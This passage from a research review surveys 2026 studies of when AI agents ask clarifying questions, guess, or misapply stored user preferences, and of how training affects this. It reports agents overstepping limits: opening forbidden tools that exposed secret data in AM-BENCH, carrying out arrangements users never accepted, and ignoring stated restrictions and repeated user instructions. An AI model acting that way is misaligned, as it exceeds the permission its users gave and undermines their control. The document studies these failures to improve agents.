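The researchers manually reviewed every task that Claude Sonnet 5 or Qwen3.8-27B failed and sorted the mistakes about Avery's wishes into four kinds.

| | The agent never considered the detail | The agent considered it and got it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ask-only | *Silent default*: it books a trip for "a few days coming up" on the dates the app had filled in | *Silent guess*: it orders a car for Avery "with friends", assuming a group of at most four, when there are five |
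| Inferable | *Missed inference*: it books a Japanese restaurant without choosing bar seating, which Avery usually picks at such places | *Wrong inference*: it records a run as the "usual morning workout", when Avery has recently switched to cycling |

At least one of these mistakes appeared in 89% of Sonnet's failures and 84% of Qwen's. The two models made them in similar proportions, although Qwen failed more often.

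The value-of-information calculation could prevent many silent guesses, because the agent has already identified the uncertainty. Qwen's written reasoning often mentions asking, then gives reasons to guess instead. A silent default is harder to prevent, because an agent that never identifies the dates as undecided has no question whose value it could calculate.

The agents already had instructions to ask, not guess, about important details they couldn't determine from the log. The researchers then went further with the same two models, requiring the agent to review the request and the log, list whatever remained unclear, and ask Avery about it before doing anything on the phone.

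| Model | Recall | Precision | Messages per task | Tasks fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.7% | 60.4% | 0.24 | 39.2% |
| With a question phase | 85.0% | 42.5% | 1.37 | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 21.2% | 70.6% | 0.21 | 26.2% |
| With a question phase | 69.0% | 60.9% | 0.84 | 35.4% |

So the models could find most of the gaps when they had to look for them first. But Sonnet now made about one unnecessary request per task, up from one in every seven tasks. Both models needed seven or eight extra messages for each extra task they got right. If the attention each message takes is worth $2 to the user, as in the seat example, the question phase is worthwhile when getting a task right is worth more than about $15 to her, which is plausible for a flight but unlikely for a playlist.

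A second experiment varied how much of the log the agents could see. Showing Qwen the 50 most relevant events raised the share of inferable details it got right from 35% to 63%, and showing it the full log didn't raise the share further. More history also reduced unnecessary questions, but Qwen's recall fell from 33.6% to 21.2%.

One likely reason is that a longer history makes it easier to produce a plausible guess. If Avery's last few reservations were for two people, an agent may treat "two" as a known fact about tomorrow's dinner. But party size depends on the occasion, so assuming it from past dinners is over-extension. More data about a user can therefore make an agent better informed but less likely to ask about what the data can't show.

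### Asking when stuck

Agents in iPrefBench asked 2.3 times as many questions when Avery's preferred option was unavailable, such as when an item was out of stock. They seem to ask more readily about an obstacle on the screen than about a gap in the request, which they can fill with a guess.

The same pattern appears in work on files and data. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 tasks, such as setting directory permissions or reporting on access logs, and made the goal, the context or the rules either ambiguous or missing. For example, the instructions might name an input file without saying what to produce from it, or leave out a ban on opening certain records. The study ran five models (GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, two versions of DeepSeek V4, and GLM-5.3) in four *harnesses*, the software that feeds a model information and carries out its actions. With complete instructions, agents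 finished 77.0% of runs and broke a rule in almost none of those.

| Problem with the request | Agent asked | Finished the task | Finished without breaking a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.9% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 30.4% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| Rules ambiguous | 5.8% | 72.3% | 33.7% |
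| Rules missing | 4.9% | 77.5% | 0.0% |

Agents asked most often when they didn't know what to produce, and least often when they didn't know what they were allowed to do. An agent has trouble starting without a goal, but it can finish a task without ever discovering that it broke a rule it didn't know about.

The zero in the last row is partly unfair, because nobody can reliably obey a rule they haven't heard. But some of the forbidden tools returned secret material or internal data, and an assistant might reasonably check before opening either. For one pairing of model and harness, 84% of the runs with missing rules finished the task and exposed such data. Whether to open it is a question of authority more than preference, and agents rarely asked.

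Nobody answered the agents' questions in these tests. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues took each run where the agent asked a question and substituted the average result for the same task under complete instructions. The estimated success rate rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when rules were missing. This assumes that the answer would have supplied everything the agent needed, so the real gains would probably be smaller.

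How often an agent asks also depends on its harness, not just its model. Averaged over the incomplete requests, the same five models asked in 26.6% of runs in a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three. How often a model asks in one product may therefore be a poor guide to how often it will ask in another.

Search agents can also avoid asking by continuing to search. For *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) wrote 211 multi-step questions, mostly in Chinese, and made one to three steps in each ambiguous or factually wrong. For example, a description might fit several films, and only the simulated user knew which one was meant. More searching turns up more films that fit. In these tests, agents that searched repeatedly instead of asking often did worse than agents that guessed.

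The questions contained 2.2 ambiguities on average, but none of the 11 models asked for clarification more than 0.84 times per question without a reminder. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro got the most final answers right (43.1%), followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro (40.8%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (39.8%). Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 times per question and got 12.3% right, although about 95% of its clarifying questions were good.

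A reminder to watch for ambiguity raised average accuracy from 28.6% to 33.7% across the ten models with usable results. But Opus 4.7 asked nearly twice as often after the reminder, and its accuracy slipped to 38.9%.

### Asking too late

A user's answer is useful only to the extent that it can still change what the agent does. An agent writing a quarterly report may spend thirty steps on the wrong table before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly answers lose their value. They gave agents tasks with information missing, prevented them from asking for it, and supplied it at a fixed point during the task. The table gives the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded, on tasks that normally take 6 to 20 steps.

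| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Learning the goal early restored almost all of the lost performance, but most of that benefit was gone by 30% of the way through the task. Information about which data to use lost its value more slowly, perhaps because agents can find some of it themselves. Getting it near the end seemed to do harm, although these averages come from small samples. In code repair, however, learning a missing rule 90% of the way through still helped, with a success rate of 0.68 compared with 0.56 for never learning it.

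Gulati and colleagues then gave three models office tasks with missing information, in 100 sessions each, and let them decide whether and when to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, at about the halfway point. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. When the missing information was the goal, these questions came much too late to be most useful.

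GPT-5.2 asked questions in half of these tasks, which the paper describes as too much. That may not have been excessive, because every task had something missing and only some of the gaps were harmless. All three models are now old, so the percentages matter less than the finding that an agent needs to ask about goals almost immediately. The question phase in iPrefBench also gets this timing right, since it puts every question before the first action.

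### Compared with people

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models in conversations with simulated users whose requests started out vague. Someone who wanted a toy excavator might begin with "I need something to keep him busy". The model could talk for up to 15 turns before it had to identify which of 15 similar tasks the user meant. On average, models identified the right one 22% of the time for shopping, 28% for professional work and 32% for coding, compared with about 7% by chance. Human performance is a more realistic standard than a perfect score, because people also have to work out what others mean.

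The researchers also had 50 people play the assistant, and these participants identified the right product 48% of the time. The paper's abstract compares this with the 22% to 32%, but the figures come from different tests. The participants worked on only five products, with users whose first requests were more specific. On those products, the typical model scored about 25%, and the best, GLM-5.1, scored 36.9%.

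People clearly did better than the typical model. Their lead over GLM-5.1 is less certain, because the margins of error are about seven points for people and six for the model. Results also varied greatly by product. Half of the models identified the right dog treats every time, while people did so 67% of the time. For an antacid, people again scored 67%, but more than half of the models scored below 10%.

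A follow-up test helps explain the difference. When Dai and colleagues gave the models transcripts of the people's conversations and asked them to pick the product, the median score rose to 49.5%. The models could work out what the user wanted once someone else had asked the questions.

Asking more often was not enough alone. GPT-5.4 usually settled on a product within about two turns, and identified the right one from a vague request 13% of the time. A small Qwen model talked for several turns longer and reached only 16%. All the models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so they might do better in normal use.

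This study also provides some evidence that simulated users are a reasonable substitute for real ones. When real people took the user's role with three of the models, the models identified the right product 40.9% of the time, compared with 42.0% for simulated users. But the real people were describing purchases they had already made, so they knew exactly what they wanted. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about users who are still making up their minds.

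### What happens in ordinary use

All of these tests remove information on purpose, so they can show that agents miss gaps, but not how often an ordinary request has a gap that matters. Their simulated users also reply at once and never get annoyed, and most of the scoring counts a minor error the same as a serious one. Records of real use provide some of the missing evidence, though nearly all come from programming.

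Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. New users interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let it act without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with 20% for newer users. As they gain experience, users seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

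Many of those stops had little to do with missing preferences. Claude stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and Claude might have learned some of this earlier by asking. Claude sorted the reasons, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions.

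An independent dataset gives a less favourable picture. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish them. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted it in 4.5%. Users pushed back after about 46% of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Baumann and colleagues note that the agent stopped much less often than in Anthropic's data, but they do not settle why. People who publish their sessions may write fuller instructions, or the two teams may have counted questions differently.

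The 46% is not a count of the times an agent should have asked a question. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 16,118 episodes, some from an earlier release of the same dataset, in which a programmer objected to something an agent had done. In 27% of them the agent had misread what the programmer wanted, and 44% of those misreadings began with an incomplete request. One agent, for example, took "pagination" to mean endless scrolling when the programmer wanted separate pages. A question would most obviously have helped with these misreadings of incomplete requests, which make up about 12% of all the episodes. In a larger group, 38%, the agent broke a rule that the programmer had already stated.

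The 12% could be too high or too low. A language model assigned the causes, and it agreed with human experts only 72% of the time. The count also leaves out cases where programmers fixed the problem without mentioning it or never noticed it, and silent defaults are especially easy to miss.

It may also be reasonable for agents to ask little when programming, because people can test code and reverse most changes. Nearly all the episodes that Tang and colleagues found created extra work for the programmer or reduced their trust, but did no irreversible damage. But a traveller whose agent accepts the app's default dates may not find out until she tries to change a ticket.

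More questions would not please everyone either. The broken rules included requests to stop asking for confirmation, which some agents ignored even after the programmer had repeated them.

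## Do assistants apply known preferences where they do not belong?

An agent that doesn't ask has to rely on what it already knows about the user, which can mislead it even when it is true. Suppose a user likes very spicy food and asks what to order at a noodle restaurant. If she is eating alone, the agent should suggest the spiciest dish. If she is sharing a bowl with a friend who struggles with spicy food, it should suggest something milder, even though her own preference hasn't changed.

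*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models on 1,227 *matched pairs* like this one. The two cases in a matched pair differ in one respect and call for different actions, and a model gets credit only if it handles both correctly. In these pairs, the preference and the request stay the same and only the situation changes, for example who will eat the food, how much money the user has, or how she feels. Each model saw the preference in a list with 15 other facts about the user and was told to use these facts when relevant.

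In one version of the test, the models chose among four replies, of which one followed the preference, two set it aside, and one answered an unrelated question. In the other, they wrote their own replies.

| Model | Chose correctly in both situations | Used the preference in both written answers | Wrote suitable answers for both situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 88.7% | 9.3% |
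| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 83.6% | 10.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 71.0% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 75.1% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 81.3% | 13.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1% | 81.2% | 12.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 92.0% | 3.6% |

All the models except Grok could usually tell the two situations apart when given replies to choose from. But even on pairs where a model chose correctly both times, it used the preference in both written answers 72% to 92% of the time. One possible reason is that the list of replies presents setting the preference aside as an option, while a model writing freely has to come up with that option itself.

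In one pair, the user drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee and asks what to order at a market counter, where she pays with a prepaid wristband. When she had plenty of credit, Claude Opus 5 chose the reply that recommended a pour-over. When she had only enough for the self-serve urn, it chose the reply that recommended the house drip coffee. But when it wrote its own reply to the second case, it told her to "skip the urn", spend the credit on food, and walk to another café later. Lu and colleagues suggest that models may treat a stored preference as a requirement and look for a way to satisfy it instead of considering whether it applies.

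The scoring of the written answers probably overstates the problem somewhat. DeepSeek V4 Flash judged them, and nobody checked its judgements against a person's. To succeed, an answer to the second situation had to show no reliance on the preference. Yet in the noodle example, both replies that set the preference aside still include chilli oil on the side, and a model that did the same might have failed. Lu and colleagues also left out answers that gave one suggestion for each circumstance, such as one dish if the user is alone and another if she has company. A real user might find such an answer helpful.

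A stricter instruction, which explained that a preference can be true without applying to the current case, helped more with choosing than with writing. Claude Opus 5 wrongly chose the preference 3.6% of the time, down from 11.5%, but it also chose the preference less often when it did apply (67.6%, down from 76.4%). In written answers, GPT-6 Astra improved the most of the five models tested. It used the preference in both situations 54% of the time, down from 71%, and got both answers right 26.8% of the time, up from 17.9%. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro used the preference in both situations slightly more often than before.

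Models may do better if they decide whether a preference applies before they start writing. A classifier that made only this decision applied the preference in 88% of the situations that called for it and 25% of those that didn't. The same classifier judged the preference *relevant* to both the situation that called for it and the one that didn't in 98.6% of pairs. A love of chillies, for example, is relevant to any question about noodles, so an instruction to use preferences "when relevant" does little to prevent over-extension.

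### Jokes for the bank

Reminders worked much better in *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which concerns how a message is written rather than what it recommends. Ten models wrote formal messages on behalf of ten fictional users to recipients such as a tax official or an admissions committee. Each user had five style preferences, only some of which suited the message. For a user who liked a humorous tone, a model began a loan application with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!"

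| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied | The same, with a reminder to be selective | Suitable preferences applied | The same, with a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 12.8% | 88.7% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 40.7% | 87.6% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 14.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 21.5% | 87.3% | 86.6% |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that a model's tendency to follow preferences rises or falls for all of them together, so models that apply more suitable preferences also apply more unsuitable ones. The four models above don't fit that pattern well. They applied nearly the same share of suitable preferences, but Gemini applied unsuitable ones twice as often as GPT-5.2. With a reminder, Gemini almost stopped applying unsuitable preferences and still applied nearly as many suitable ones.

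The reminder may have helped more here because the situation is easier to recognise. Any model that considers the recipient can infer that a loan officer expects a formal letter. In the case of the hiccuping friend, the model has to work out how the hiccups relate to the sauce.

### Irrelevant, repetitive or too agreeable

A preference can also be wrong for an ordinary request. Someone who likes music with a strong rhythm may ask for something to help her sleep. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gave models explicit instructions to judge whether each preference should be ignored, should support the answer, or should dominate it. When the right choice was to ignore the preference, people chose correctly 86% of the time, GPT-5 12%, and DeepSeek V3, the best of the four models, 38%. When judging several preferences at once, people got every one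 right in 73% of cases and the models in 2% to 6%.

All of these models are old now, but the proposed remedy, RP-Reasoner, is still interesting because it interprets the user's request as a pragmatic reader would. It estimates how likely the user would have been to phrase her request this way if she had wanted the preference applied.

Suppose the agent thinks the music lover is equally likely to want fast or slow music for sleeping. If she wanted fast music, she would know this was unusual and mention it, say, 80% of the time. If she wanted slow music, she would have no reason to mention it. She would therefore make a plain request 20% of the time in the first case and almost always in the second, so a plain request lowers the chance that she wants fast music from 50% to 17%. RP-Reasoner improved the models' accuracy by about 35% and fixed nearly 80% of a set of bad answers from a large commercial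 assistant.

In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) sorted over-personalisation into three kinds: bringing up personal details that are irrelevant to the question, giving nearly the same answer to different questions, and agreeing with the user when she is wrong. They wrote 1,700 questions to provoke these failures. Assistants scored 26% to 61% lower with a memory of the user than without one. Part of this drop was inevitable, because an assistant that knows nothing about a user has no personal details to bring up.

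The results for agreeing with false statements are more informative, because an assistant without memory can make that mistake too. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score for resisting factual errors fell from 89 out of 100 without memory to between 56 and 62 with a memory system. The memory systems contributed to this drop by retrieving memories even when none were related to the question. The models then gave these memories more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length.

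### Preferences that stay where they were learned

Other tests find that models extend preferences too little. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced RealPref, which includes preferences that a model should carry over to a new topic because the same reason applies. For example, a user who chooses cruelty-free, eco-friendly beauty products may want eco-friendly cleaning supplies too. All seven models did worse on new topics than on the original ones. A one-sentence reminder to consider the user's past preferences helped all of them. With the reminder, five did better on new topics than they had on the original topics without it, so they were often able to extend a preference but didn't do so unprompted.

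The results of RealPref and PairPref may differ partly because of how the models received the preference. In PairPref, they had it in a short list. In RealPref's test of new topics, they had to infer it from experiences the user had mentioned in passing, in a chat history of about 37,000 tokens (word fragments). The same assistant could easily overuse a preference listed in its notes and overlook one it has to infer.

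Some of the under-extension may also be reasonable caution. GPT-4.1 wrote the preferences for the new topics, on the basis that someone could rationally infer them from the original ones. A real user might buy eco-friendly cosmetics and still want the strongest bleach for her bathroom. The test would then penalize a model for correctly not extending her preference.

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found errors in both directions with more recent models. The researchers built 200 simulated users from over a million anonymised social media interactions, added chats and calendars, and set tasks that ranged from answering questions to ranking posts. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code scored highest of eight combinations of model and software, with 53.7% overall.

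Many failures came from not using what was known about the user. When models had the user's entire history in front of them, 18% of their failures came from overlooking evidence in it. When they worked from condensed notes, 22% came from information that the notes lacked or the model didn't retrieve. Agents were especially bad at warning users who were about to make a mistake. If a user's calendar shows a flight from JFK and she asks about trains to Newark, the agent should tell her that she has the wrong airport. No agent handled more than 12.5% of such cases correctly.

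The same agents kept applying preferences that were no longer current. Interests can fade quickly. Jiang and colleagues followed 1,554 of them through about a month of activity, and 13% declined. In tests of expired preferences, such as an interest in cruises after the user had finished planning one, GPT-5.5 relied on the old preference in 26% of its answers when it used condensed notes. The share was 51% when it used Mem0, because Mem0 retrieves facts that match the topic whether or not they are still current.

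Giving an agent notes about a user instead of the full history doesn't reliably make it more restrained. On three tests of whether models could leave out personal details, Gemini 3.5 Flash improved from 57% with the full history to 70% with notes, while GPT-5.5 fell from 75% to 71%. Gemini improved most on sensitive events such as a divorce or a job loss, which it revealed inappropriately in 37% of answers when it could see the original posts and 6.5% when it had notes. Jiang and colleagues suggest that Gemini uses notes as background, while GPT-5.5 treats anything in them as safe to mention.

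### Who decides where a preference belongs?

All these error rates depend on a judgement about whether a preference applied, and the user hardly ever made that judgement. In PairPref, GPT-5.5 wrote the situations and another model checked them. Two people later judged a sample of 200 pairs, but 107 of those had been revised first, and the models were tested on the original versions. Both judges agreed with the original labels for 90% of the sample. For another 8%, they agreed that the preference applied in only one of the two situations, but chose the opposite situation from the one in the label.

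Yoon and colleagues used three of the paper's authors as judges and kept only the preferences on which all three agreed. They also dropped situations where people's views might reasonably differ, such as a message to an ex-partner about sharing responsibilities. This filtering makes it clearer that the remaining errors are errors, since hardly anyone wants a joke in a loan application. But, as in iPrefBench, it leaves out the uncertain cases, where an agent would most need to know the particular user.

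An outsider can say what most people would want, but the scope of a preference depends on the person who has it. The coffee drinker's profile says she *only* drinks hand-poured coffee. She might well prefer no coffee to a cup from the urn, in which case Claude's advice to skip it was what she wanted, even though PairPref counts it as a failure. Another user with the same note in her profile might just want caffeine. A single label can't be right for both users, and an agent that can't tell which one it is serving shouldn't be sure whether the preference applies.

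Sometimes other people's wishes count as well as the user's. The chilli lover might be happy to order the hottest dish even if her friend would suffer. Most people would still say that the agent should suggest something milder, but that judgement is about what she owes her friend, not what she prefers.

One alternative is to use what people did next, as one task in PersonaMem-v3 does. The agent ranks 16 posts, and the correct first choice is the one the user went on to engage with. The best agent scored 35 out of 100. However, each simulated user combines the records of about ten real people, so the next click doesn't belong to any one person.

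### Treating a preference as permission

What a user has permitted should be easier to establish than what she prefers, because she either agreed to it or she didn't. A user may dislike sales pitches without having authorised her agent to turn them down. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents keep track of the difference between preference and permission. It uses 160 scenarios in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, and varies only the user's response.

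In one scenario, the assistant offers to accept invitations automatically whenever the user's calendar is free. In the first version, she replies, "Perfect, make that the default going forward." In the second, she ignores the offer and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. In the third, she agrees, but only for friends from her painting class. Months later, a colleague invites her to birthday drinks on a free evening. The assistant should accept in the first version and ask her in the other two.

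Chen and colleagues tested four models with several memory systems, with the full conversation history, and with no history. They counted a pair of cases as correct only if the agent acted when it had permission and asked when it didn't.

- *Sensitivity*, the share of correct pairs when the user had either accepted or ignored the proposal, ranged from 0% to 23%.
- *Contextual selectivity*, the share of correct pairs when the user had accepted within limits and the new request fell either inside or outside them, ranged from 0% to 43%.

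Such low scores can come from asking too often as well as from acting without permission. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite carried out 72% to 84% of the proposals users had ignored, depending on the memory system. Qwen3.8-Flash with Mem0 carried out only 26% of them, yet its sensitivity was just 13%. Most of its failures must therefore have had another cause, probably not acting on arrangements the user had accepted.

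Models also failed to follow limits that users had set. One user agreed to video calls "with Leah only". When she later asked for a call with her editor, Priya, three of the four models set up a video call without checking. All three had the entire conversation, and one mentioned the restriction while setting up the call.

Memory systems often made this worse by recording what the assistant had proposed without recording whether the user agreed. In another scenario, the assistant suggested choosing audiobooks read by their authors, and the user changed the subject. The memory system LangMem then noted that she "prefers author-narrated audiobooks", and all four models bought one for her on that basis. When two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, kept an ignored proposal, they stored it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86% to 100% of the time. These notes had less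 basis than an overbroad note about a correction, which at least starts from something the user did.

Adding information to an assistant's memory could do further harm if the user's response is left out. When Chen and colleagues added the text of the assistant's proposals to Qwen's memories in Mem0, Qwen carried out 53% of the proposals the user had ignored, up from 26%. The share fell to 29% when they also added whether the user had accepted each proposal.

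Most of the models tested, including GPT-5.4-mini, were small and fast, and larger ones might do better. But stronger reasoning alone may not be enough. Turning on reasoning in DeepSeek's model raised its sensitivity only from 6% to 16% when it had the full conversation, but from 43% to 73% when it had a clear record of what the user had accepted.

The proposed remedy, called Grounding Layer, works alongside an existing agent and memory system without retraining either.

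1. It keeps a ledger of each arrangement, with who proposed it, whether the user accepted it, what limits she set, and the part of the conversation that supports this.
2. Before the agent does anything consequential, such as spending money or sending a message, fixed rules compare the action with the ledger.
3. It searches the original conversation for proposals or changes that the ledger may have missed.

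With the full history available, the ledger and its checks raised sensitivity from 6% to 56% for DeepSeek and from 13% to 49% for Qwen. With LangMem, unauthorised actions fell from 30% to 9% and from 44% to 8%, respectively. The agents still got about half the pairs wrong, but a smaller share of their errors were unauthorised actions.

Real conversations are less clear-cut than these scenarios. In a large collection of ChatGPT conversations, Chen and colleagues found that users didn't respond to 24% of the assistant's proposals and accepted 41% only implicitly, by going along with them. The models treated implicit acceptance much like no response. If a user ignores the agent's offer to answer her invitations but later thanks it for answering one, she may have accepted the arrangement or may only have been pleased on that occasion. The ledger's rules have to treat her thanks as one or the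 other.

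## How do instructions and training change when assistants guess?

Developers don't want their assistants to guess as freely as they seem to in these tests. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents about how their models should behave, including when requests are unclear.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says Anthropic's Claude models should interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want new content. Claude should also consider the user's final goals. If it notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but need not fix them. It should also respect preferences the user wouldn't think to mention, such as keeping code in the same programming language.

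When a request could mean several things, Claude should look for "the most plausible interpretation". It shouldn't make assumptions "beyond what is reasonable" about what the user "really" wants, and it "should ask for clarification in cases of genuine ambiguity".

Claude has to judge what is reasonable and which ambiguities are genuine. If it is 64% sure that the traveller wants an aisle seat on her holiday, the aisle is the most plausible interpretation, but it will be wrong about one time in three. Claude should decide whether to ask based on how much a wrong seat would matter to her, but the rule on clarification doesn't mention this.

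This vagueness is deliberate. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgment to strict rules, except where mistakes would be severe or judgment may be unreliable. They also worry that training on a narrow rule can change a model's behavior more broadly. For example, a model trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation might learn to put protecting itself ahead of helping the person. A rule to ask about every uncertainty could plausibly have a similar effect. They add that being unhelpful is never automatically safe, which is a reason not to ask by reflex.

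OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. *Introducing the Model Spec* listed "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among the first version's defaults. By the version covered in *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0*, this had become "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". The later wording was a guideline, the weakest kind of rule in the Spec, which context can override without the user saying anything.

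The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), it advises a model facing an unclear request to cover every interpretation if it can, check when the user might regret her request on reflection, and otherwise seek clarification as needed. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection, "consider context carefully", explains how memories and past conversations should inform a model's view of what someone wants. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should use this context, but it shouldn't overgeneralise from it or let it override the details of a request. The model still has to work out how far each preference applies.

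OpenAI is firmer about predictions of what a user would decide if she thought harder. If she is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that she might regret it, but it must not treat that prediction "as a decision the user has already made". Under the same principle, a booking agent could not treat its estimate of the traveller's taste as her instruction.

Askell and colleagues warn that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

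These documents influence the models mainly through training. Anthropic uses its constitution to create training data and rank responses, as Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Spec and evaluates them against it, according to *Our approach to the Model Spec*. So a rule about asking questions can only help if training rewards good questions, which the usual way of rating replies makes difficult.

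### Why a guess can outscore a question

Developers commonly train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare possible replies, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) argues that this favours guessing, because raters usually judge one reply at a time and the benefit of a clarifying question comes later.

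In the earlier seat example, asking was worth the $2 it cost the traveller, because the agent was only 64% sure she wanted the aisle. But a rater who sees just the first reply is comparing a finished booking with a question that has cost $2 and achieved nothing yet. The rater will probably prefer the booking.

In symbols, let θ be what the user wants, q her request, a the assistant's reply and o her response to it. Rating single replies trains the assistant to maximise

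E[U(θ, q, a)]

while the user cares about the whole conversation:

E[U(θ, q, a₁, o₁, a₂, …)]

The rater is also usually not the user. A rater who doesn't know that the traveller wanted a window seat can't tell that the assistant was wrong to confidently book an aisle seat. Herlihy and colleagues cite earlier evidence that raters may like longer and more detailed answers than users do, which would also lead them to rate a one-line question lower.

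They sampled 600 requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations, and more than 23% left out something important. For example, "Suggest me places near 72nd St where I can park my car" doesn't name a city. GPT-4 usually answered even these requests directly. Much less often, it hedged by covering several possibilities in a long reply, or asked up to three questions.

This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, and they call the link to training a conjecture. They didn't compare GPT-4 with a copy trained on ratings of whole conversations. GPT-4 may also have failed to detect that anything was missing, in which case better ratings of its questions wouldn't have been enough.

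Training on correct answers can have a similar effect. Gemma learned less from training on the flights that users would choose than from training on a Bayesian assistant's guesses.

### Giving a question credit for its answer

If raters undervalue clarifying questions because they don't see what happens next, one remedy is to simulate the turns that follow. Michael Zhang, Bradley Knox and Eunsol Choi did this in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2025). According to M R and colleagues, the method simulates several users who each mean something different by the same ambiguous request. Each simulated user answers the assistant's clarifying question, and the method prefers the question that best helps the assistant recover what each user meant.

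In the earlier question about who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, one simulated user means the 1947 film and another means the 1994 remake. Asking "Which version?" would let the assistant answer both users correctly. Asking "Do you like old films?" might get a reply that fits either user, so it would score lower. Naming one actor without asking would satisfy only one user.

CollabLLM, also from 2025, extends this from a single question to longer conversations. Its reward combines how well the task turned out, how efficient the conversation was, and how engaging the user would find it. These can conflict. A chatty assistant may be engaging without getting the traveller a better seat, so the reward also needs to count efficiency. CollabLLM also includes a test on open-ended writing with real people.

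M R and colleagues, whose image assistants stopped asking too early when left to decide for themselves, measured more directly how much a conversation achieved. They began with a very detailed description of an image, split it into separate details, hid some of them, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. A simulated user who knew the full description answered the assistant's questions but never volunteered anything. The assistant's reward was the share of the hidden details that made it into its final description:

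reward = Σ wᵢχᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ, summed over the hidden details

where wᵢ is the importance of detail i, and χᵢ is 1 if the assistant recovered it and 0 if not. If it recovers two details with weights of 0.9 and 0.6 but misses one with a weight of 0.3, it scores 1.5/1.8, or 83%.

Some simulated users also ran out of patience, and the assistant didn't know when this would happen. This limits the number of questions without a set penalty for each one, and it should teach the assistant to ask its best questions first. For a picture of a family at breakfast, the best question depends on what the picture is for. If it is for a furniture catalogue, the wood of the table matters more than the food.

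In a preregistered study with 76 participants and 456 sessions, people matched a reference image significantly better with the trained assistant than with the untrained model. They also answered significantly fewer questions and spent less time overall. This is some of the best evidence that training with simulated users can help real ones. It is weaker evidence that the assistant learned which details matter most, because scores with and without the importance weights were almost perfectly correlated and ranked every evaluation the same way.

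### Comparing a question with no question

Even a reward based on the final result can give credit to a question that didn't help. Suppose an agent asks about seats and then books the right one nine times out of ten. If it would have been right just as often without asking, the question only wasted the user's time. If it would have been right six times out of ten, asking raised its success rate by 30 percentage points. An observer who sees only the conversations in which the agent asked can't tell which is true.

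Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, therefore train on both kinds of conversation:

1. They take a conversation up to some point and hold the simulated user's hidden goal fixed.
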